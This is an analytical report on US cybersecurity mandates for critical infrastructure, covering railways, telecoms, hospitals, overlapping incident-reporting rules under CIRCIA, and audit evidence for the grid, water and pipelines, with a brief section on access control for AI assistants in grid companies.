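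In June 2021, weeks after the Colonial attack, railway trade groups began drafting a plan for government and industry to improve cybersecurity across all kinds of transport. Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told a House committee in November that they had sent it to the TSA that summer and got no answer, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*. He said that every measure the government then announced was already in the industry's plan, and that no official had told the railways of an emergency that would justify skipping notice and comment.

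The TSA should have answered, if only because it needed the railways' cooperation. But the overlap weakens Farmer's claim that the orders were unnecessary. The orders would have required little more of companies that had already adopted the measures, and they also bound any company that had not.

Farmer's detailed objections were better, and the TSA eventually met some of them. Farmer argued that requiring coordinators to be American citizens would be very difficult for the two big Canadian railways, and that the duty to report incidents was so broad that it would bury officials in trivial reports. According to FreightWaves' *TSA directs freight railroads to bolster cybersecurity, report incidents*, the association said the December 2021 orders addressed some of its concerns. By September 2026, according to a TSA notice, railways had 72 hours to report an incident. Coordinators who are not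 American citizens must now belong to a trusted-traveller scheme, so a Canadian company can appoint a Canadian who has passed a security check.

In the same notice, the agency estimated that 67 operators would spend 22,167 hours a year on the paperwork, or about 330 hours each, well under half the figure for pipelines. In April 2026 it had estimated 846 operators and 210,684 hours. Such a large correction is a reason to be careful with these estimates, including the ones for pipelines.

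Canadian National, through its American subsidiaries Grand Trunk and Illinois Central, challenged three versions of the TSA's protection order in the Seventh Circuit, those of May 2024, July 2024 and May 2025. Cost was a large part of its motive, since the TSA expected its proposed permanent rule to cost freight railways about $100 million a year, and the companies were already paying much of that under the orders. Nine states, led by South Carolina, supported the challenge. South Carolina's attorney general accused the TSA of imposing "oppressive new obligations" (South Carolina Attorney General, *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads brief*, 2024). The railway associations also supported it, arguing that the agency had shown no emergency that could justify repeatedly renewing the order, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*.

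The railways lost on every point in *Grand Trunk*, decided on 21 August 2025. The judges accepted that a lasting threat can be an emergency. They rejected the argument that the TSA's statute lets the agency take security measures itself but not impose them on companies, noting that the statute also lets it issue regulations to carry out its duties. They took the Transportation Security Oversight Board's approval of each order as a sign that the whole executive branch agreed, which was a generous reading because the board answers to the president. They found no public record that the board had approved the May 2025 order, but presumed that it had.

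Courts do not always let the TSA skip public comment. The same month, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency in a dispute about screening airport workers because it had let only airport operators comment, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The TSA had used an ordinary procedure in that case, not the emergency power that protected its cyber orders.

The D.C. Circuit's January 2026 decision in the Spokane airport case also helps explain why the TSA has fared better than the EPA. The airport argued that Congress had withheld the power to regulate cybersecurity from the TSA, because it had passed five cybersecurity laws without giving the agency a regulatory role. The court answered that none of the five concerned aviation security. The EPA could not have made the equivalent argument, because the 2018 water law covered the computers that the agency wanted states to inspect.

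The railway orders remain in force. The permanent rule that would replace them is the one proposed for pipelines, and it is equally stuck.

### Telecoms

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into several of the largest American telephone companies and stole data, including communications from presidential campaigns. When the intrusions became public in autumn 2024, the press reported that the hackers had reached the systems that companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires companies to be able to provide such wiretaps. Section 105 of the act requires each company to ensure that interceptions on its switching premises happen only with a court order or other lawful authority.

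The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, based a security mandate on section 105. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means, which took effect immediately. The FCC reasoned that a company with intruders in its network cannot ensure that nobody is intercepting calls unlawfully, so the section must require companies to secure their networks. The FCC also proposed an ordinary rule under which companies would write plans for managing cyber risk and certify each year that they had done so.

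The EPA had tried something similar with water. Both agencies took a duty that Congress had written for another purpose and argued that nobody could fulfil it without securing computers. The FCC's argument was harder to make, because section 105 concerns interception on a company's own switching premises, while the EPA's survey rules covered all the equipment in a waterworks. Telephone and cable associations asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that it had misread the act and that a general duty to be secure did not tell companies what to do.

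On 20 November 2025 the FCC, by then under Republican control, voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rule. The majority agreed that the earlier reading was wrong. It also cited steps the companies had taken since the intrusions, such as faster patching and tighter control over who could log in. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that the government would have no way to enforce voluntary promises.

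The majority probably had the better reading of section 105, and after *Loper Bright* a court might well have agreed. That was a good reason to drop the ruling, but a weak reason to drop the proposal as well, because the FCC could have put the proposal through notice and comment and drawn on its other powers.

In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to set up a group of companies, experts and officials that would write voluntary security practices for the telecom industry. Starks reported that independent assessors would certify companies that asked for it (*Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, 2026). Some cyber officials told reporters that public apathy about the intrusions had weakened the case for rules. Warner called the hack the worst in the history of American telecoms, yet his bill contains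 no mandate. Cruz said, as the gas pipeline lobby had in 2018, that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated.

The group would have 18 months from the bill's passage to finish its work. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, companies might not see the practices until mid-2028, almost four years after the intrusions became public. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

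### Hospitals

Hospitals already had a binding security rule. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the Department of Health and Human Services to set security standards for electronic health information. The department issued its Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it substantially in 2013. The rule covers hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the contractors that handle their data.

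The rule is too flexible. It divides its measures into "required" and "addressable" ones, and an organization can skip an addressable measure if it records why the measure is unreasonable in its case and adopts a suitable alternative where one exists. Encryption of stored records is addressable, so in practice a hospital can satisfy an investigator with a well-written explanation of why it has not encrypted them.

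In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments for much of the country. They got in through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity, the same weakness DarkSide used to get into Colonial Pipeline. Many hospitals and pharmacies could not bill insurers for weeks, and the criminals took data on roughly 190 million people.

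The department proposed a much stricter rule at the end of December 2024 and published it on 6 January 2025. It would make nearly every measure compulsory. Organizations would have to encrypt health data, use multi-factor authentication, keep an inventory of their equipment and a map of their network, scan for weaknesses every six months and commission a simulated attack every year. They would also need written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours.

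The department estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. The Coast Guard estimated about $1.2 billion for ports over the whole period. Hospital groups said that small and rural hospitals could not afford the rule, and several health associations asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to withdraw it. They also argued that it conflicted with a 2021 law that tells the department to consider an organization's recognized security practices when it sets penalties. That law does not limit what the department may require, so cost is the more serious objection, as it was for small water systems.

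The proposal was still pending at the end of 2025, when the department listed May 2026 in its published agenda as the target for a final rule. The 2003 rule stays in force in the meantime.

### Which mandates lasted

The table compares these cases with the three from earlier sections. FERC is still revising the grid's standards. In September 2026 it approved a new version of the physical security standard, with a deadline of October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

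| Sector | Explicit power? | Route | Who pays | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Yes, the statute names cybersecurity | Industry drafts, FERC approves | Customers, through transmission rates | Yes |
| Ports | Yes, since 2018 | Notice and comment | Port, platform and ship operators | Yes, though plans are not due until July 2027 |
| Chemical plants | Yes, over plant security | Rules ordered by Congress | Plant owners | No, the law expired in July 2023 |
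| Pipelines | Broad power over transport security | Emergency directives | Pipeline companies | Yes, by yearly renewal |
| Railways | Broad power over transport security | Emergency directives | Railways and transit agencies | Yes, by yearly renewal, and upheld in court |
| Water | Only for utilities' own assessments | Interpretive memorandum | Utilities and their customers | No, withdrawn in October 2023 |
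| Telecoms | No, a wiretapping law | Declaratory ruling | Telephone companies | No, rescinded in November 2025 |
| Hospitals | Yes, over health records | Notice and comment | Hospitals, insurers and contractors | The 2003 rule did; its replacement was still a proposal at the end of 2025 |

The statute behind a mandate is the best guide to whether it lasted. The EPA and the FCC each stretched a law that Congress had written for another purpose, and each lost its mandate within a year. Apart from the chemical rules, every mandate that an agency imposed under a security law is still in force. That includes the TSA's orders, although its statute does not expressly give it power over pipeline or railway computers. Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, and the TSA's two programmes are hardly separate evidence because they rest on the same statute.

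Procedure mattered less than the water case might suggest. The TSA skipped notice and comment and has kept its orders in force for five years, because Congress had authorized it to skip that step. The hospital proposal followed the ordinary procedure under a clear statute and stalled, which suggests that a good legal basis protects a finished rule better than it helps an agency finish one. Cost may explain why that proposal stalled, but it does not explain the other outcomes in the table. Operators bear most of the expense in nearly every sector, and chemical companies, which had already paid to comply, lobbied to keep their rules.

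The chemical programme had a security statute, working inspectors and the support of almost the whole House, but its law had an expiry date. The grid and port rules continue unless somebody ends them, and the TSA can renew its own orders. The chemical rules could continue only if the House, the Senate and the president agreed to extend them by a fixed date. Congress uses expiry dates to make itself review programmes, yet in July 2023 the Senate let this one end without a vote on whether it worked. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired in much the same way on 30 September 2025, after Paul, by then chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, had opposed a simple extension. Congress revived that law in November.

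## Overlapping incident reports and the effort to merge them, 2022 to 2026

Agencies have found it easier to make companies report attacks than prevent them, because a reporting rule needs few inspectors and no agreement about what good security looks like. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) counted 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies that set cybersecurity requirements for private companies. Of these regulations, 48 require companies to report incidents.

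The agencies wrote these rules separately and for different purposes, so a company that works in several sectors may have to file several reports on one attack. Other companies do not have to file any. GAO found 15 incident-reporting regulations in finance, 11 in transport and two in energy, but its table has no entry for water.

GAO's count identifies possible overlap but does not measure how much it burdens companies. GAO searched the regulations for keywords and treated rules as potentially duplicative if they called for the same type of report. A bank subject to several of the 15 finance rules would not necessarily have to report the same facts more than once.

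### One intrusion at a combined utility

Suppose an investor-owned utility supplies a region with electricity, gas and water. An intruder steals an engineer's password, enters the office network and reaches the control computers for all three services. Security staff confirm this at 9 a.m. on a Monday. All three services are running normally and nobody has demanded money. The electricity control centre is rated medium or high impact under the CIP standards, and the gas pipelines are on the TSA's list of critical systems.

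| Recipient | Deadline | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| E-ISAC (the grid's warning centre, which NERC runs) and CISA, under the CIP-008 standard | One hour after the utility determines that a system was compromised; the end of the next day for a failed attempt | Compromise or disruption of a high- or medium-grade control system or the electronic barrier around it |
| Department of Energy, on form DOE-417 | One hour if the attack interrupts the power system or meets NERC's definition; six hours if it could affect reliability | A cyber event that affects, or could affect, the power supply |
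| CISA, under the TSA's pipeline directive | 24 hours after the utility identifies the incident | Almost any unauthorized access or malicious software, including events still under investigation |
| Investors, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Anything a reasonable investor would consider important |
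| CISA, under CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | 72 hours after the utility reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours after it pays a ransom | In the 2024 proposal, a substantial loss of data or systems, a serious effect on safety, or disruption of business |
| EPA | None | No federal duty to report a cyber incident |

The utility must file its reports on the electricity system by 10 a.m. on Monday and its pipeline report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If CIRCIA were in force, the utility would also have to file a report with CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday, which would be the third CISA received about the same intruder. If executives decide on Wednesday that the break-in is material, the company must tell investors by the following Tuesday.

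Federal law does not require the utility to report the intruder's access to the water pumps. If the water became dangerous to drink for any reason, the utility would have to warn customers and consult the state within 24 hours. State laws may require additional reports.

The deadlines also start at different moments. One starts when the utility makes a determination about an incident, another when it identifies an incident, and another when it reasonably believes one has occurred, so staff have to record what they knew and when. The engineers who can best describe the intrusion are usually also busy trying to remove the intruder.

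Inconsistent definitions can also leave the government with less information. Utilities sent NERC only 16 reports in the first four years of the current CIP-008 standard, and none described an incident that met NERC's full definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Under an earlier version, utilities reported some incidents to the Department of Energy but not to NERC, which was part of the reason FERC ordered broader reporting in 2018. Utilities can now submit a CIP-008 report on the Department of Energy's form. This is a small precedent for merging reports, though an easy one because both reports concern the grid.

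### What Congress ordered

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 to give the government a single view of serious attacks across all 16 sectors. Voluntary reporting had left the government poorly informed about Colonial Pipeline and about SolarWinds, a 2020 operation in which Russian spies entered federal agencies and companies through a software update. SC Media reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure.

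The act itself sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. It left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count, within broad limits.

CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. These are organizations in any of the 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, plus some of any size, such as certain hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors, and water systems serving more than 3,300 people. Poireault reported that 72,000 of the 316,000 are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department.

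CISA estimated the cost to industry at about $1.4 billion over eleven years, or roughly $4,400 per organization. The average is low because most organizations would not have a reportable incident in any given year. Those that did would have to keep logs, messages and other evidence for two years.

CISA could ask an organization that failed to report for information and, if it got no adequate answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. If the organization ignored the subpoena, CISA could refer the case to the Justice Department, which could sue. Federal contractors could also lose the right to government work. The act sets no fines for late reports.

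The act exempts state and local governments from these enforcement powers, and local governments own most of the larger water utilities. CISA would therefore be unable to enforce a city water department's reporting duty, but it could subpoena an investor-owned utility.

Congress offered companies some protection in return. The public cannot obtain their reports under freedom-of-information law, and regulators cannot use a report as evidence against the company that sent it. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks pointed out to Poireault that these protections do not cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. A company that reports on time therefore has more legal protection than one that waits.

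The act also exempts a company from reporting an incident to CISA if it already gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, provided that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. How much duplication this removes depends on how many agencies sign such agreements and how strictly CISA interprets "substantially similar".

### The missed deadlines

Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. The proposal came out in April 2024, about three weeks late, which made the final rule due in October 2025.

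On 4 September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda moved the rule's deadline from October 2025 to May 2026, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* reported. Lauren Boas Hayes, who had run the programme at CISA, had already argued that the agency would struggle to meet the October deadline without a confirmed director. She welcomed the delay because it gave officials time to settle the policy questions, according to CyberScoop.

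CISA then planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but cancelled them when its parent department's funding lapsed. It held them from 15 to 18 June, after the May target had passed. About 250 people attended the first meeting, where speakers from health, car making, construction and local government warned about overlapping reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026).

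Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the July agenda set a new target of September. CISA sent the final text to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, so it missed that target too.

The funding lapse explains only two or three months of a delay of more than a year. Most of the rest seems to come from a change of administration, the lack of a confirmed director and disagreement about scope. Many commenters had asked CISA to cover fewer organizations, demand less information and align the rule with existing rules.

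White House reviews often take a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that its review of the CIRCIA rule was still pending on 10 November. CISA has not released the text, so companies do not know how far it departs from the proposal. No company has had to file a CIRCIA report in the more than four and a half years since the act, while attackers have gained AI tools that Congress could not have planned for.

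On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. The agency did not announce whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA.

### What operators told GAO

Members of Congress asked GAO to gather industry's views on overlapping rules, and it held panels in May 2025, September 2025 and July 2026. In March 2026, GAO's companion report *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) described the second panel, whose seven members came from different sectors. One said their sector already had to report to its regulator within an hour, and that CIRCIA would add another report within 72 hours. Several said time spent on duplicate reports left less for dealing with the attack. Another asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?"

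Panel members thought small organizations suffered most, because they often have no compliance staff. Large ones have the staff but may also have to follow foreign rules.

According to the July 2026 panel, a credit union might have to report one incident to its regulator within 72 hours and to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, while a company subject to the SEC's rule has four business days. Each rule defines an incident differently. Energy representatives named eight federal regulations they considered duplicative or conflicting.

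These accounts are credible but come from a narrow group. GAO chose panel members from organizations that had already commented on CIRCIA or on an earlier White House request about conflicting rules, which favours those with complaints. The two energy members in July represented associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive power suppliers, so nobody spoke for the cooperatives and city-owned utilities with the fewest staff. No panel estimated the hours or money lost.

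### Why no office can merge the rules

The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that Congress created in 2021, coordinates efforts to streamline cyber rules. In 2023 it asked companies and other organizations where the rules conflicted and received 86 responses, according to the R Street Institute's *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science*.

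CIRCIA also created a council of agencies to reconcile incident reports. Drawing on the council's work, the Department of Homeland Security recommended in September 2023 that agencies adopt a model definition of an incident and model deadlines. GAO found that the department had not reported any progress on its eight recommendations by May 2026. A separate forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024. President Biden had ordered a harmonization plan by April 2025, but the new administration paused that work while it reviewed his order.

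The Trump administration made simplifying cyber rules one of the six pillars of its March 2026 strategy, but by July it had not published an implementation plan. GAO first sent questions to the National Cyber Director's office in September 2025 and still had no answers in June 2026.

Better coordination would help, but the director has no power to change another agency's rules. Each rule depends on a separate statute, and normally only the agency named in that statute can amend the rule, usually through notice and comment. Several of the agencies, including FERC and the SEC, are independent of the president. In February 2025 President Trump ordered them to send important new rules to the White House for review. The White House can use this review to delay a new rule, but existing rules stay in force until the commissions change them.

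The definition of an incident is even harder to change for the grid, because FERC would have to order NERC to revise CIP-008. A common definition for the combined utility would therefore need the agreement of the SEC, the TSA, the Department of Energy, CISA and FERC, and then a vote by the power industry.

One member of GAO's second panel wanted the director to have "a clear mandate and authority to manage independent regulatory agencies". Several others feared that a single authority would impose the same rules on very different sectors. A Senate bill, the Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act, is a compromise that would set up a committee of regulators under the director. Senators introduced it in July 2024 and again in May 2025, but it had not become law when GAO reported on the panel.

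In the meantime, the director can most easily influence the CIRCIA rule, because CISA belongs to an ordinary department. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). When Congress passed the act, it did not order any agency to drop a rule, according to Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*. The simplest way to reduce overlap is therefore to narrow the CIRCIA rule, which would also be the first federal rule requiring water systems to report cyberattacks.

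### The case for keeping some duplication

Some reports overlap because their recipients need different facts. NERC's centre needs to hear within an hour, even if the utility knows little yet, so that it can warn other control rooms. The Department of Energy needs to know whether the power will stay on. CISA looks for the same intruder in other sectors, so a fuller account after three days may be more useful to it. Investors need to know what the attack will cost.

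A single report could not serve all the agencies. The SEC's filing is public, while CISA's reports are confidential because they may describe weaknesses that the company has not fixed. A common deadline would also do harm, because a 72-hour limit would deprive the grid of its early warning and a one-hour limit would leave CISA with reports that contain almost nothing.

Companies that ask for harmonization often also ask for lighter rules. The comments on CIRCIA included requests to match other agencies' rules and requests to cover fewer organizations. A company can reasonably want both, but covering fewer organizations would reduce the information the government receives, while matching the rules would not.

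The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues in *Why Cyber Regulatory Harmonization Won’t Work* that harmonizing rules is the wrong goal because it would not necessarily make any of them more effective. The evidence does not settle this question. One member of GAO's second panel suggested testing whether reporting within 48 hours has any economic benefit over reporting within 72, and regulators have set their deadlines without such a comparison.

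Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argue that merging the rules matters less than it used to because AI can do much of the repetitive compliance work cheaply. They are probably right about copying the same facts into several forms, but software cannot remove a conflict between two rules. For example, one energy representative told GAO that the grid's standards on protecting sensitive information conflict with rules requiring utilities to send that information to regulators. Somebody also has to decide, with incomplete facts, whether an intrusion meets each rule's definition, and the company is responsible if that decision is wrong.

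The duplication among the utility's three reports to CISA is the easiest to remove because they all go to the same agency. The TSA and CISA are both part of the Department of Homeland Security, so they could agree that one report satisfies both the pipeline directive and CIRCIA without waiting for Congress or an independent commission.

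## What audits and studies say about whether mandates work

Companies would probably resent overlapping rules less if they knew the rules worked, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Government auditors have checked whether utilities follow the rules, and a few academics have counted data breaches or interviewed the people involved. No published study seems to have measured whether a mandate made an American power company, pipeline or water utility harder to attack.

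### Water: behind the certificates

The 2018 water law relies on utilities to certify that they have assessed their own security. The EPA Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that 81 percent had done so, but some of their documents did not meet the law's requirements. According to the EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024), over 70 percent of the systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law. Some assessments did not consider how well the utility's systems would withstand an attack, and some documents had no strategy for improving cybersecurity. Inspectors also found default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access.

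The EPA did not publish how many systems it inspected or how it chose them. If inspectors went first to utilities they already suspected, the 70 percent figure is too high for the country as a whole. The figure also measures missing documents rather than weak defences, and the agency did not count the systems that had default passwords.

Even so, the inspections cast doubt on the certificates. If the inspected utilities were typical, about half of all covered utilities certified their work and still broke the law, even assuming that every utility that failed to certify was also in violation. The EPA was in no position to notice, because it did not review the quality of the assessments or keep accurate contact details for water systems, according to its inspector general. It took about 100 enforcement actions between 2020 and May 2024, or about one for every 96 covered systems, so a utility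 that filed a poor assessment could reasonably expect to hear nothing.

In October 2024, investigators for the EPA's inspector general examined large water systems from the outside, as an attacker would. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) covers 1,062 drinking-water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. The investigators mapped the utilities' more than 75,000 internet addresses and 14,400 domain names, and used a passive scanning tool to look for weaknesses. The tool scored each finding by its likely impact, the risk to the utility and how often it appeared. Findings that scored above seven points were critical, and those between four and seven were high-risk.

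| Result on 8 October 2024 | Systems | People served |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-risk weakness | 97 | 26.6 million |
| Medium or low risk, with an open portal visible from outside | 211 | 82.7 million |
| All systems scanned | 1,062 | 193 million |

About 9 percent of the water systems scanned had a serious weakness visible to outsiders. All of them are among the largest in the country and are covered by the 2018 law, so the scan cannot show how they compare with systems outside the law. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the scan covered only a fraction of the tens of thousands of American water systems. The EPA told the publication that it was reviewing the findings.

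A passive scan like this does not test logins, so it cannot show whether a controller still has its factory password. It also cannot show whether a firewall separates the office computers from the pumps, or whether staff know how to run the plant by hand. It can miss equipment that connects through a mobile modem, because the internet address may belong to the phone company, not the utility.

The scan may also overstate the danger. Email security was one of the five categories it scored, and a badly protected email account may not give an attacker easy access to the chlorine controls. Some of the 97 systems may therefore be in little danger of losing their water supply. Other systems that passed may have controllers that anyone with the right address can reach.

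Persuasion can fix some of these problems without a mandate. In October 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed equipment, found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities online. Forty of them let anybody operate the equipment without a password. Censys told the EPA and the software's maker, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 percent were still open to strangers. That is better than any documented result of the 2018 law, and it took months instead of years. But it was an unusually easy case, because every facility used the same software and one supplier could reach them all.

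This kind of help depends on government funding. In September 2026, CISA ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). Tatyana Bolton, who runs the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, said that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner". Small utilities that relied on the assessments now have fewer ways to find weaknesses in their systems.

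### The grid: ten years of audits

There is much better evidence for the power grid. FERC's staff have audited several power companies against the CIP standards every year since the 2016 fiscal year, in addition to the routine audits by NERC's regional organizations. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes the method. The auditors request documents, then visit the company in person and online. They interview engineers and managers, watch staff demonstrate their procedures and inspect equipment in the field. For some requirements they check a sample of records.

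FERC (2019) reported that most of the security processes and procedures its auditors examined met the mandatory requirements, and its staff reached the same conclusion in 2025 and 2026. The auditors inspect equipment and question the people who run it, so this is good evidence that the audited companies mostly obey the standards. The EPA has nothing comparable for water.

But FERC does not name the companies, explain how it picks them or give a figure for "most". The audits also test whether a company follows the standards, and a company could follow them all and still have a weakness that the standards do not mention.

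The auditors' most persistent complaint concerns the grades that decide how much protection a control centre needs. A centre that controls generators with a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts or more in one interconnected grid belongs in the medium grade. Companies have found several ways to arrive at a lower one:

- In FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024), the problem was control centres at a single site that companies had separated only by software. FERC's staff said companies should grade them as one centre.
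- In 2025 some companies had left small generators on local power lines out of their totals. Auditors had come across companies running more than 500 of these, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, which is roughly the output of a large power station.
- In 2026 a parent company or contractor was running generators for several companies from one control point. Each company graded its own share as low, although the total met the medium threshold.

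The 2026 examples come from *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises power companies on the standards. The summary also describes new solar, wind and battery plants that were selling power before their owners had registered them with NERC or categorized their computers. One owner operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering. FERC's staff blamed confusion about when a plant built in phases counts as being in commercial operation. That explanation sounds plausible, but the delay also saved the owners money.

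An intruder who took over one of these shared control points could switch off as much power as a large station produces, while facing only the basic defences that the standards require of small sites. The audits found this problem, but the thresholds date from a time when a few large plants produced most of the power, and the industry has since added thousands of small ones. NERC (2026) concluded in its own review that most of the operational technology behind the grid now falls outside the medium and high grades.

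In March, FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for low-grade systems. Companies will have to check remote users' identities, protect their passwords in transit and watch for malicious traffic. This will help, although the standard still sorts systems into grades.

### AI tools in grid companies

FERC's 2026 audits also examined power companies' own use of AI tools. Staff found that chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called "super intelligence" tools, were increasingly common on networks that the CIP standards cover. Companies generally had the tools under control, but they varied in how they handled the tools' access to grid computers and to sensitive information about those computers.

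NERC wrote the standard with human employees in mind. It requires a company to authorize each person's access, review it periodically and withdraw it when the person leaves. These rules are hard to apply to an AI assistant. If the assistant can read a folder of network diagrams and answers questions from anyone in the company, it may reveal the diagrams to an employee who was never cleared to see them. Somebody has to decide whether to authorize the assistant, the people who use it, or both.

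Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that an employee's access usually stays the same until someone changes it, but a supplier can add features to an approved AI tool, connect it to new data, or replace the model while keeping the product's name. A tool that could only summarize documents in January might be able to send commands by June, and the company's records would still show a valid approval. Ampyx Cyber suggests that certain changes, such as new permissions, should automatically reopen the approval. The firm sells this kind of advice, but the suggestion is sensible, and a company could adopt it without waiting for a new standard.

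The audits show that regulators with binding rules can at least notice a new technology while companies are still adopting it, although the audits do not show that any of these tools caused a security incident. No one can do the same for water systems, because the EPA has no standard that would require inspectors to ask about such tools.

### What the grid standards changed

Researchers studying the CIP standards mostly examine how companies behave, because the outcome is so hard to measure. Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied the standards with Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University. In *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, Clark-Ginsberg concluded that such rules are imperfect but may improve how complex industries manage risk.

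The standards were also imperfect because companies could avoid them. Early versions covered equipment only if it used a dial-up line or the kind of network connection that the internet uses, so a company could escape the rules by keeping an older type of cable. That might make the equipment safer from distant hackers, but also harder to monitor. More clearly harmful was some owners' decision to withdraw power plants from the plans for restarting the grid after a blackout, because plants in those plans counted as critical and had to meet the full standards. NERC later put such plants in the low grade.

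Critics of the CIP standards often complain about a compliance culture, in which staff work to satisfy auditors rather than to stop intruders. The standards encourage this because auditors can fine a company for missing a 35-day patch review, but not for failing to anticipate a new kind of attack. Engineers therefore tend to spend their spare time on patch records.

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond regulatory capture* gives a more favourable account of the industry's part in writing the rules. Scholars often worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, but the paper argues that this worry has limited understanding of where expertise comes from. When Congress passed the 2005 act, few people in government or the power companies understood both hacking and high-voltage equipment. Writing, disputing and auditing the standards gave both sides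 a reason to train such people. If that is right, part of the benefit of a mandate is the trained staff it produces, and an agency that relies on persuasion may never acquire them. The TSA's pipeline branch, for example, had one employee in 2014.

### Pipelines: little to go on

The public evidence on pipelines since 2021 is much thinner. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined how the TSA carried out its 2021 directives and called for better tracking of operators' submissions and better follow-up. GAO had found a similar weakness in the voluntary programme five years earlier.

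The TSA should now have the information to do better. Operators have had to send it their yearly test results since July 2023, and the first full three-year cycle should have ended in the summer of 2026. The agency could publish totals without naming operators, or at least an anonymous summary like FERC's. Without either, outsiders can see that the directives exist and that operators file the paperwork, but not whether the barriers between office computers and pumps work.

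The TSA might struggle to judge whether its pipeline security mandate works. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* argues that a rule is not performance-based if its outcomes can't be measured, and nobody can measure a pipeline's security the way a regulator measures pollution from a chimney. The TSA therefore checks whether an operator has carried out the steps in its approved plan, which is closer to an ordinary rule about methods. Lawfare favours a hybrid of several kinds of regulation and treats the TSA's revised directive as an example.

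### Comparisons between regulated and unregulated companies

Most of the statistical research concerns thefts of personal data, because state laws make companies disclose them and researchers can count the disclosures. In 2014 the law professor David Thaw used public records of breaches to compare two kinds of regulation. Federal law makes organizations such as hospitals and banks write their own security plans. State laws make companies notify people whose data is stolen, but usually exempt encrypted data, so in effect they direct companies to encrypt it. Thaw concluded that the two kinds together worked better than either alone.

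Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used a stronger design. States passed their breach notification laws in different years, so the researchers could compare identity theft in states that already had a law and states that did not yet. They estimated in 2011 that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. This comparison is hard to repeat for the grid or pipelines because each federal mandate applied to the whole country at once.

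Research on health care gives opponents of mandates some support. In 2014 Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that organizations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures afterwards, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the spending. A manager who buys a tool to satisfy an inspector may choose it less carefully or never learn to use it. The finding is a reason to write mandates carefully, but it does not show that the same organizations would have spent the money without pressure.

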